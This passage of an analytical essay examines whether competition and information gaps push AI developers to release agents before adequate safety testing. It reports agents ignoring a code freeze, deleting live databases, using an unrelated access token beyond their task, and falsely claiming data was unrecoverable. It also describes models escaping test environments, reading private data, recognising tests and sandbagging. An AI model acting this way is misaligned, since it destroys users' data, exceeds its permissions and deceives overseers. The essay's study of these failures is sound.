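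These cases suggest that Anthropic sometimes found its promises impractical for internal reasons, and the same may have been true of the pledge to pause. In version 3.0, it also calls its earlier lists of required controls too rigid. The Wall Street Journal's explanation is that Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers this explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

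Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of one developer pausing while others race ahead, a situation it fears but says "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's exception, by contrast, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Both documents show that the companies make the safety they promise depend partly on what their rivals do, but neither shows that a company skipped a particular test or released a particular model too early.

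### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote in a draft of its share prospectus that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, and that a leading AI company has to release them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". A company has to tell investors in its prospectus what drives its revenue and what might reduce it. Wang and Soni, two Reuters journalists, saw the draft in September 2026, and Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October.

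The public version contains the same tension. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that strengthening safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

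Anthropic's finances help explain why a delay would be costly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use its models, and many of them can cut back at any time. But the company has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, largely regardless of how much computing capacity it uses. If customers moved to a rival's better model, Anthropic would lose the revenue and still owe most of the money.

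Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That would be very fast growth for almost any other company, but the commentator thezvi describes the quarter as a rough patch relative to OpenAI. He attributes this partly to users disliking several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also mentions seasonal effects. If he is right about the models, customers respond to differences in quality within months, so releasing a better model late is expensive. Customers could punish a dangerous product just as quickly, provided they could recognise it.

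Enforcing rules on customers can cost money too. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn money from them while it investigates.

Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and its financial return as unclear, according to Wang and Soni. It did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft, but said in a separate statement in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carries out, the share was 12%, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

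Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Six per cent of that would be about $360 million. This figure is rough because the sample week may not have been typical and the $5.9 billion includes uses other than research. The percentage is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic tests its products enough, because reading a model's outputs closely takes skilled people and time, but far less computing than training the model.

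Safety work has to compete for computing power with training new models and serving paying customers. Anthropic told investors that it manages its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more of it than the company has.

Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in the risk section of a prospectus, because shareholders may sue if the share price falls over a danger the company failed to mention. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's warning that safeguards could slow it down relative to competitors is therefore weak evidence that they have done so. The filing's factual statements deserve more trust, because a false one could bring legal trouble.

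thezvi believes that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company in its prospectus for investors and played down its willingness to pay for safety. If so, the prospectus may exaggerate how commercially the company behaves. Even in the draft, Anthropic wrote that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI, and it presents itself to business customers as a safety-minded supplier.

### How long testers get

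In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's new framework appeared shortly after such reports.

OpenAI said in the framework that it was changing its testing methods because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before. It could therefore release them more often, and it wanted tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers now goes through automated tests. OpenAI occasionally checks these tests with slower work, such as biology laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more of it. Outside organisations test a model when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

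A cut in testing time from months to days could therefore matter little if software now does in an afternoon what people used to do in weeks, or a good deal if people have simply stopped looking for dangers that only they would find. Neither the number of days nor OpenAI's explanation shows which is the case, because automated tests that suit a fast release schedule may or may not be good enough.

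In 2026, some testers were still complaining, in the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached the developer's limit on requests, so they could not run large tests before the launch. Competition was not the only cause, because tests had also become expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI systems, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

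Companies let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluator METR, thinks this is why testing times are short and access is limited. On his account, the lack of a binding rule matters at least as much as competition. The two explanations are compatible, since competition can motivate a company to shorten a test that no rule requires.

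Faster development may also shorten testing even if no one decides to cut it. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If a new model is ready in half the time and testers get the same share of the schedule, they have half as many days.

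Connecting these reports to competition would require comparing the time testers got when a rival was about to launch with the time they got when none was. Axios did not make this comparison for individual releases, and the testers it spoke to described a general squeeze during a race to get models to market. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research also argues that the time just before a public release is no longer the most important. He says outsiders should examine models earlier, because a capable model that pursues goals its makers did not intend could do harm during training or internal tests. By this reasoning, a company could give testers a generous month before launch and still have deployed the model too early among its own staff.

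### Delays, pauses and a shelved model

Companies also gave up time and revenue in 2026, which does not follow from a simple version of the competition argument. Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate, made months after the event.

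The Mythos decision also fits the race models, in which a leader far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Anthropic promised in its February policy to delay some models when it was in that position. A decision made with rivals close behind would be a harder test of whether a company will wait.

OpenAI's decisions are more informative here because it had strong rivals at the time. It paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. If the report is right, neither overconfidence nor competitive pressure stopped OpenAI from acting on its own test results.

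Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training after failures in its own testing. A mistake had left the cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access. Four models reached real systems belonging to other organisations, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One early model found a stored password, gained administrator access and read a person's private information.

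The prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the initial training of a new model. On 30 November Amodei announced that this stage would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as describing the same delay. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

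Part of this delay would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models and intellectual property from theft. A thief could misuse a copied model, but could also sell it or use it to compete with Anthropic. The company would bear much of that loss itself, so it has a commercial reason to prevent theft. Work on the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches human intentions, is better evidence of restraint, because more of the benefit goes to other people. In November, Amodei gave both theft prevention and alignment work as reasons for the delay.

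Outsiders have trouble checking such a delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The objection is fair. However, Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by inventing the delay in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Outside evaluators could settle the question if they had the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR.

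Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Many funds had to buy shares that day because the stock was joining major indexes, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. But it suggests that they did not consider six weeks ruinous, and managers who expected investors to punish any pause may have been too pessimistic.

### The call to slow down

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. These dates, which Wang and Soni placed side by side, are poor evidence of a rushed release, even though they look contradictory. Training and testing a model takes much longer than ten days, so the essay could have changed the launch only if Anthropic had stopped a nearly finished product. Anthropic had also tested Opus 5.5 for dangerous behaviour, including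 escape attempts that the company provoked in an experiment. The dates don't show whether a careful company would have tested for longer.

Anthropic argues that slowing down has to be a joint effort. It told investors that frequent releases are part of staying at the frontier. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but believes the rest of the plan is useless unless the whole industry takes part. Amodei added in November that he opposes stopping altogether because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at only six to twelve months.

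A company in a collective action problem would ask for a rule and keep pace with its rivals in the meantime. Amodei's proposals fit this description. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, and exempts safety research. But a company that did not want to slow down at all could make the same proposals, since it risks little by supporting a rule that may never pass. It would not, however, accept delays of its own that would lose it customers or a lead over its rivals.

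Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. He also relays Amodei's example of competition helping safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer that neglects safety may lose staff as well as customers. thezvi replies that Anthropic spreads its practices by competing at the frontier, which also encourages others to race.

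### Before or after the incidents

The order of events in 2026 largely, but not entirely, suggests that companies held back mainly after public failures. If so, their restraint is weaker evidence of how they behave when nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic suspended tests after its own models had reached other organisations' systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay announced in November, but he announced it after months of such reports and growing pressure on the industry.

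The main exception is Mythos, which Anthropic held back for months before the Hugging Face intrusion in July. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before customers received the model, but by then the summer's incidents had shown what its agents could do and had drawn attention to how the company handled them. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have shelved a model with the same test results a year earlier.

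A public incident can make a company more careful in two ways. It can make another accident more harmful to the company, because regulators, customers and journalists are now watching. A company that had knowingly accepted the risk would then be better off waiting. An incident can also show managers that they were wrong to believe their agents were safely contained, and they would then pause even if nobody else had noticed. Outsiders cannot tell from a pause whether the company had been responding to incentives or had been overconfident.

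## Why buyers do not make sellers wait

Buyers can make a hasty vendor delay a release only if they know which agents are safe. They can find out in an afternoon whether an agent writes working code, but not how likely it is to delete a database.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the argument with a market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only lemons. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

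A used car's quality is already fixed when its owner sells it, but an agent's vendor decides how safe to make the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested agent is worth $1,000 a year to a customer and a thoroughly tested one is worth $1,200, because the customer expects $200 less damage. Testing costs the vendor $50 per customer, so it is worth doing. But customers who cannot tell the two products apart will pay the same for both, so a vendor that tests earns $50 less per customer than one that does not. If every vendor reasons this way, none tests, and customers learn to expect an untested product and pay $1,000. Each customer and their vendor together lose $150 a year that they could have shared.

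A vendor cannot set its agent apart by announcing that it is safe, because a careless rival can make the same claim. Customers also learn little from experience, because serious accidents are rare. If one vendor's agent destroys the data of 1 in 100 customers each year and another's destroys the data of 1 in 1,000, then after a year 99% of the first vendor's customers and 99.9% of the second's will have lost nothing.

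All this concerns damage to the buyer. Buyers have even less reason to pay for preventing external costs.

Anderson, a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, used Akerlof's argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson and Moore later wrote that many software markets have aspects of a lemons market.

Anderson also explains why software companies hurry. A program becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, the first copy costs millions while further copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so companies profit by winning users early and repairing the product later. Anderson sums up this approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

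Security can even make a product harder to sell. A company that sells a platform, such as an operating system, needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes that work harder. Anderson points out that the access controls in Windows NT were often irrelevant, because most applications either ran with an administrator's full powers or needed dangerously powerful services switched on.

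### What buyers of 30 agents could find out

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what the developers of 30 agents had made public by the end of 2025. They found 95 candidates with the help of AI search tools and kept those that met three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also had to matter, for example by attracting at least 10,000 web searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. The final 30 were 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms for automating office work.

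Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stop, and at least one other person checked every entry. The researchers used only public material and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many of the others run on a model that has a system card, but testing the model alone cannot show what happens once another company has connected it to tools and given it a memory. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents showed the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only the same four had published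 safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Most of the gaps were in safety and social impact. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on these topics (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). Business platforms had the largest share of missing safety entries, at 66%, although their customers are companies, which might be expected to ask more questions than private users.

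These results support the premise that buyers cannot see how safe an agent is, but they do not show that developers skipped the tests. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from a confirmed "none", and say they may have missed internal evaluations. A vendor may also show its results to large customers in confidence. Even when a test has taken place, buyers may learn little about it. An outside firm tested how easily attackers could break into the office platform HubSpot Breeze, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

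Buyers should worry when a vendor publishes no results, because a vendor with good results has a reason to publish them. If buyers assumed that silent vendors had something to hide, every vendor with decent results would publish to avoid suspicion. Few have, which suggests that most buyers do not assume this, or that publishing hurts a vendor more than suspicion does. For example, a vendor that admits to a 2% failure rate may look worse than a rival that has never measured its own.

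Perhaps many vendors have no results to publish. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes this objection to Anderson. Akerlof's sellers know which cars are lemons, but the post argues that sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey shows ignorance among users of security products, and the post admits that this does not settle whether the sellers know more.

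The objection is plausible for agents, because most vendors build on someone else's model. Staufer and colleagues write that a platform's maker cannot foresee every way its customers will use it, and that the customers cannot inspect the model. If nobody knows how safe an agent is, requiring publication of existing test results would reveal little, because someone would first have to run the tests.

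Anderson's point about winning users early fits the Index's findings less well. Of the 30 agents, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software, and 9 let the customer choose between models from different companies. Both features make switching easier than leaving Windows was in 2001. A vendor that releases an agent early and plans to fix it in later versions may lose its customers before the fixes arrive. But customers who cannot tell which rival is safer will switch to the agent that does more.

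### Deployers in a hurry

Buyers may also be in too much of a hurry to check the tools. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Deloitte, another consultancy, found that about 80% of companies had no mature controls over their agents. Deloitte sells advice on such controls, so it benefits when executives find the figure alarming. Lacking mature controls is also less serious for a company whose only agent drafts emails than for one whose agents can move money.

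Some of the hurry comes from buyers' own executives. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, told his staff that teams asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. An order like this gives managers a reason to deploy agents quickly. It doesn't require them to skip safety checks, and Shopify may have run plenty, but a manager who delays an agent to run more checks has to explain the delay.

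The person who chooses a product is often not the one who suffers when it fails. Anderson writes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate or even defective from big-name suppliers, because nobody gets fired for choosing a famous brand. Buyers who lack safety information may also rely on a famous name instead. After the PocketOS accident, the company's founder stressed that he had been using the industry's flagship model through its most heavily marketed coding tool.

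Many vendors leave safety to the companies that deploy their agents, so it matters more when those companies rush. Of the 13 business platforms in the Index, 7 describe safeguards that the customer can set up but do not describe any sandboxing, which confines an agent so that its mistakes cannot reach other systems. A company without mature controls is unlikely to set up these safeguards well.

### Two deleted databases

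In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. SaaStr had told the agent to stop changing the code and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent also claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, recovered it himself, as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports.

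Replit had given the agent this access. Its apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, so an agent allowed to work on the app could also destroy the customer's records. SaaStr writes that it never imagined development and live data shared a database. This is hidden quality in Akerlof's sense, because the vendor knew how it had built the product and the customer found out through the accident.

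Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. He also promised better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation was in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's later documentation describes live and development databases running on different systems. SaaStr praised the changes but noted that users still could not enforce a code freeze.

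Replit separated the databases quickly, which suggests that it could have done so before selling the product to companies with live data. SaaStr considers a shared database unsafe for any serious commercial application, and a careful vendor would probably have delayed the release until the databases were separate. The release therefore comes close to the definition of rushed deployment, although Replit may have been working on the separation for months.

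More parties contributed to the accident at PocketOS. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database. The next morning, rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

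No one had meant to let the agent do this. It found an access token, a long password used by software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the account. Crane says that Railway didn't warn of this and offered no tokens with fewer permissions. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that such tokens did exist, but concedes that the company hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much power. The agent had more access than it needed, like the Windows programs that ran with an administrator's powers.

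Cursor should have provided another check. The deletion was a terminal command, and according to Cursor's *Agent security*, the tool asks for approval before every such command unless the user has switched this off. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched it off. He quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop actions that would destroy live systems, and cites earlier cases in which they failed.

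Crane feared the data was gone for good, because Railway's documentation said that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. But Railway kept separate disaster backups and has since recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Railway then gave software the same 48 hours to undo a deletion that people using its website get, and it now delays deleting backups too. On the overpowered tokens, Abdelwahab promises only to look again at how Railway presents the choice. Neither he nor Crane mentions any change by Cursor.

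Railway knew how to prevent instant deletion, since its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo one, and it knew that its programming interface had no such delay. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns another customer's volume, deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Any buyer who read the documentation closely could therefore have learned this, and PocketOS is partly at fault for building its business on a service whose backups it had not checked. But few small companies have time to read all their suppliers' documentation.

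In both cases the vendor acted within days of a customer's public complaint. Other buyers also learn from bad publicity about a danger they could not see before. But publicity helps only after an accident, and it mainly helps victims who can attract attention.

### Buyers who held back

Some buyers refuse agents they consider too risky. Wired reported in February 2026 that Meta and other technology companies had restricted or banned staff use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, over security concerns. After its accident, SaaStr advised businesses to use tools like Replit's for prototypes and unimportant applications, and to keep traditional methods for anything critical. Vendors that want the critical work have to win such customers back.

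Several features of the agents in the Index suggest that vendors respond to such demand. Business agents tend to have a narrower range of actions than the others. HubSpot Breeze asks for human approval by default, though agents triggered automatically can run without it. Of the 30 agents, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and 18 are covered by a scheme for outsiders to report security flaws.

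Buyers can check most of these features themselves by pressing the stop button or watching the agent ask for permission, but they cannot see how often the agent would do damage if nobody pressed the button. Most developers left out that kind of information. The lemons argument therefore seems to hold for safety that buyers cannot see, but not for every kind of safety. A vendor under pressure from buyers has more reason to add an approval prompt than to spend another month testing.

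Approval prompts are also useful only if the buyer has the patience to read them. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row may switch the prompts off or stop reading them.

### Contracts, insurance and certificates

A buyer who cannot judge a product can still insist that the vendor pay if it fails. Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud shows how much liability can matter. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The law put the burden of proof on American banks, but a contract can also move losses to the party best able to prevent them.

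Crane's list of demands, which he drew up after the accident, reads like a draft of such a contract. He wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored separately from the original data, and a published promise of how quickly the vendor will restore lost data. A small company like PocketOS usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms, so the buyers who can negotiate are mostly large.

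When business buyers ask for assurance, vendors seem to provide it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard for 5 of the 30 agents, but no published safety results for 25. The standards they mention include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which mainly cover how a company protects data, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it manages its AI work. None of these covers how often an agent will exceed its instructions. Buyers apparently got the kind of assurance they were used to requesting for older software.

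Insurers can discover which agents are dangerous more easily than individual buyers can. A customer who uses one agent for a year will probably see no accident, but an insurer with thousands of customers would see enough claims to compare products. It could then charge more to cover a dangerous agent, or refuse to cover a company that lets agents delete data without approval. In November 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If insurers exclude these claims, companies that deploy agents bear the losses themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they get no help from insurers in choosing a safer product.

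The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a private standard for agents, AIUC-1. A vendor whose agent passes an audit receives a certificate to show customers and insurers. This could solve the problem in the invented example, because a vendor that tests its agent could prove that it did and charge up to $200 more. Staufer and colleagues do not name AIUC-1 among the standards in their findings, but it was only a few months old when they stopped collecting data.

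A certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and Anderson's account of earlier schemes is discouraging. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government both carried out the evaluations and relied on them. Under a later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluator, which gave them a reason to look for the one that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Evaluators could in theory lose their licence, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he was involved in.

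A certificate tied to substantial insurance is more credible than one that a vendor simply buys, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand a strict audit. But after an accident, the certificate may help the vendor more than the customer. Anderson warns that a court may be less willing to order a company to hand over its technical records once an official evaluator has approved the product.

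## How developers come to overrate what they understand

A vendor must know how safe its agent is before it can hide this from customers. Developers know far more than their customers because they can read the logs, rerun any task and inspect the model, but they can still make two mistakes. They can overestimate how reliably the agent follows instructions, for example by assuming it will respect a code freeze. They can also underestimate its ability to do things nobody intended, such as finding a powerful access token in an unrelated file and using it to delete a live database.

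Either mistake makes an early release look safe. A team that overrates reliability expects few accidents, and a team that underrates the agent's abilities expects the accidents to be small. The company then sets Δp or L too low in the release inequality and underestimates how much another month of testing would save.

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes in ordinary work but can do more damage when something goes wrong. People who still think of agents as clumsy may not check whether a more capable one could escape its test environment.

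### Why short demonstrations mislead

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99.5% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job. Suppose also that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. In a demonstration of ten steps, the agent succeeds with a probability of 0.995¹⁰, or 95%. In a job of 200 steps, the probability is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

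A team that watched twenty of these demonstrations would see 200 steps and have the same 37% chance of seeing no mistake. To complete the long job 95% of the time, the agent would have to average no more than one mistake in about 3,900 steps, instead of one in 200.

Real errors are rarely independent. The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and correct a mistake, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline. But the paper also cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

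The formula is also too pessimistic if mistakes cluster in certain jobs. An agent might make no mistakes in nine kinds of job out of ten but get 5% of the steps wrong in the tenth. If each kind were equally common, it would get 99.5% of all steps right and complete 90% of its 200-step jobs. Its developer could easily fill a demonstration with the nine kinds that work and never discover that the tenth almost always fails.

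One mistake can also lead to others, because an agent works from a record of what it has done so far and may build on errors in that record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on a test of general research questions, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers judged by hand which steps were wrong. Self-conditioning makes recovery less likely and can turn a small early mistake into a large one by the end of a job.

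*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Postman, measured the effect of task length directly. It gave 19 models simulated office jobs that involved requesting data from other programs and repairing failed requests. The models completed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20. The 74% excludes chains that no model completed, which may have been very hard or may have had incomplete instructions. Including them lowers the figure to 61%. Even so, the models did 33 percentage points better on the long chains than the independence formula predicts, probably partly because a model could often finish a chain without doing every subtask in it.

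Wan and colleagues gave 19 models five attempts at each task. The models scored within seven points of each other when one success was enough to count a task as solved, but the gap between the best and worst was 44 points when all five attempts had to succeed. A company demonstrating its agent will naturally show a successful attempt, so viewers learn little about how often the agent fails.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found a similar gap between occasional and dependable success. It measured task length by how long a skilled person takes. The tasks a model completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completed half the time.

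Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a job. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays roughly constant, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. He later concluded that the risk falls as a job goes on, which would mean an agent deserves more trust after a good first hour. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data cannot support this conclusion. If some jobs are harder than others, the hard ones fail early, leaving the easy ones, so the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant or rising within every job.

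Zhao proposes running the same task several times and counting how often two runs both succeed. Applied to METR's data, this method gave no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model, and it suggested that the risk rises for five leading models in an older set of results. These findings depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Developers learn much less from one attempt at each of many tasks than from repeated attempts.

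Some dangers appear only in long jobs. An agent that works for hours has to compress its record of earlier steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, points out that a compression method designed to keep what helps with the task can discard safety instructions that have not yet been relevant. The agent could follow the instruction "never touch the live database" throughout a short demonstration, then lose it in the third hour of real work. The survey concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

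Developers may also assume that an agent becomes dependable as it becomes more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, despite much larger gains in capability. Larger models were often less consistent from one attempt to the next. The comparison, from February 2026, does not cover later models.

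### What tests before release miss

Longer tests would expose many of these failures. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, that reliable testing became harder in 2025. One reason is that more models can now distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real jobs and 5% of the tests it mistakes for real jobs, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises four out of five tests, its developer will see it misbehave in 1% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. If the next version recognises 19 out of 20, that figure will drop to 0.25%. The model will seem four times safer to the developer, even though it behaves exactly as before in real use.

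Models have also become better at finding loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which can make them look more reliable than they are. In some experiments, models have done worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. This can lead a developer to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has. These experiments do not show how often models sandbag in tests before real releases.

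Even a model that treats every test as real will face situations in use that its testers did not think of. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. In another study, users could get around a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

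Even a realistic test can miss rare failures. If an agent does something destructive in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, a developer that tests it on 300 jobs has a 74% chance of seeing no destructive action. Customers who give the agent 100,000 jobs a day would see about 100 daily.

In older safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. AI developers cannot yet do this, partly because they cannot read most of a model's reasoning from its internals. What a model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, so no engineer can look up the rule that governs whether it will delete a database. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, but according to Bengio and colleagues, its methods rely on major simplifications and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

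A developer becomes overconfident if it treats a clean test result as proof of safety, or if it trusts the impressions its staff have formed by using the agent every day. An experiment with programmers showed that such impressions can be badly wrong. Ignorance alone does not make a developer overconfident, because a team that knew how weak its tests were would have more reason to wait.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

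In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. They recruited 16 people who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

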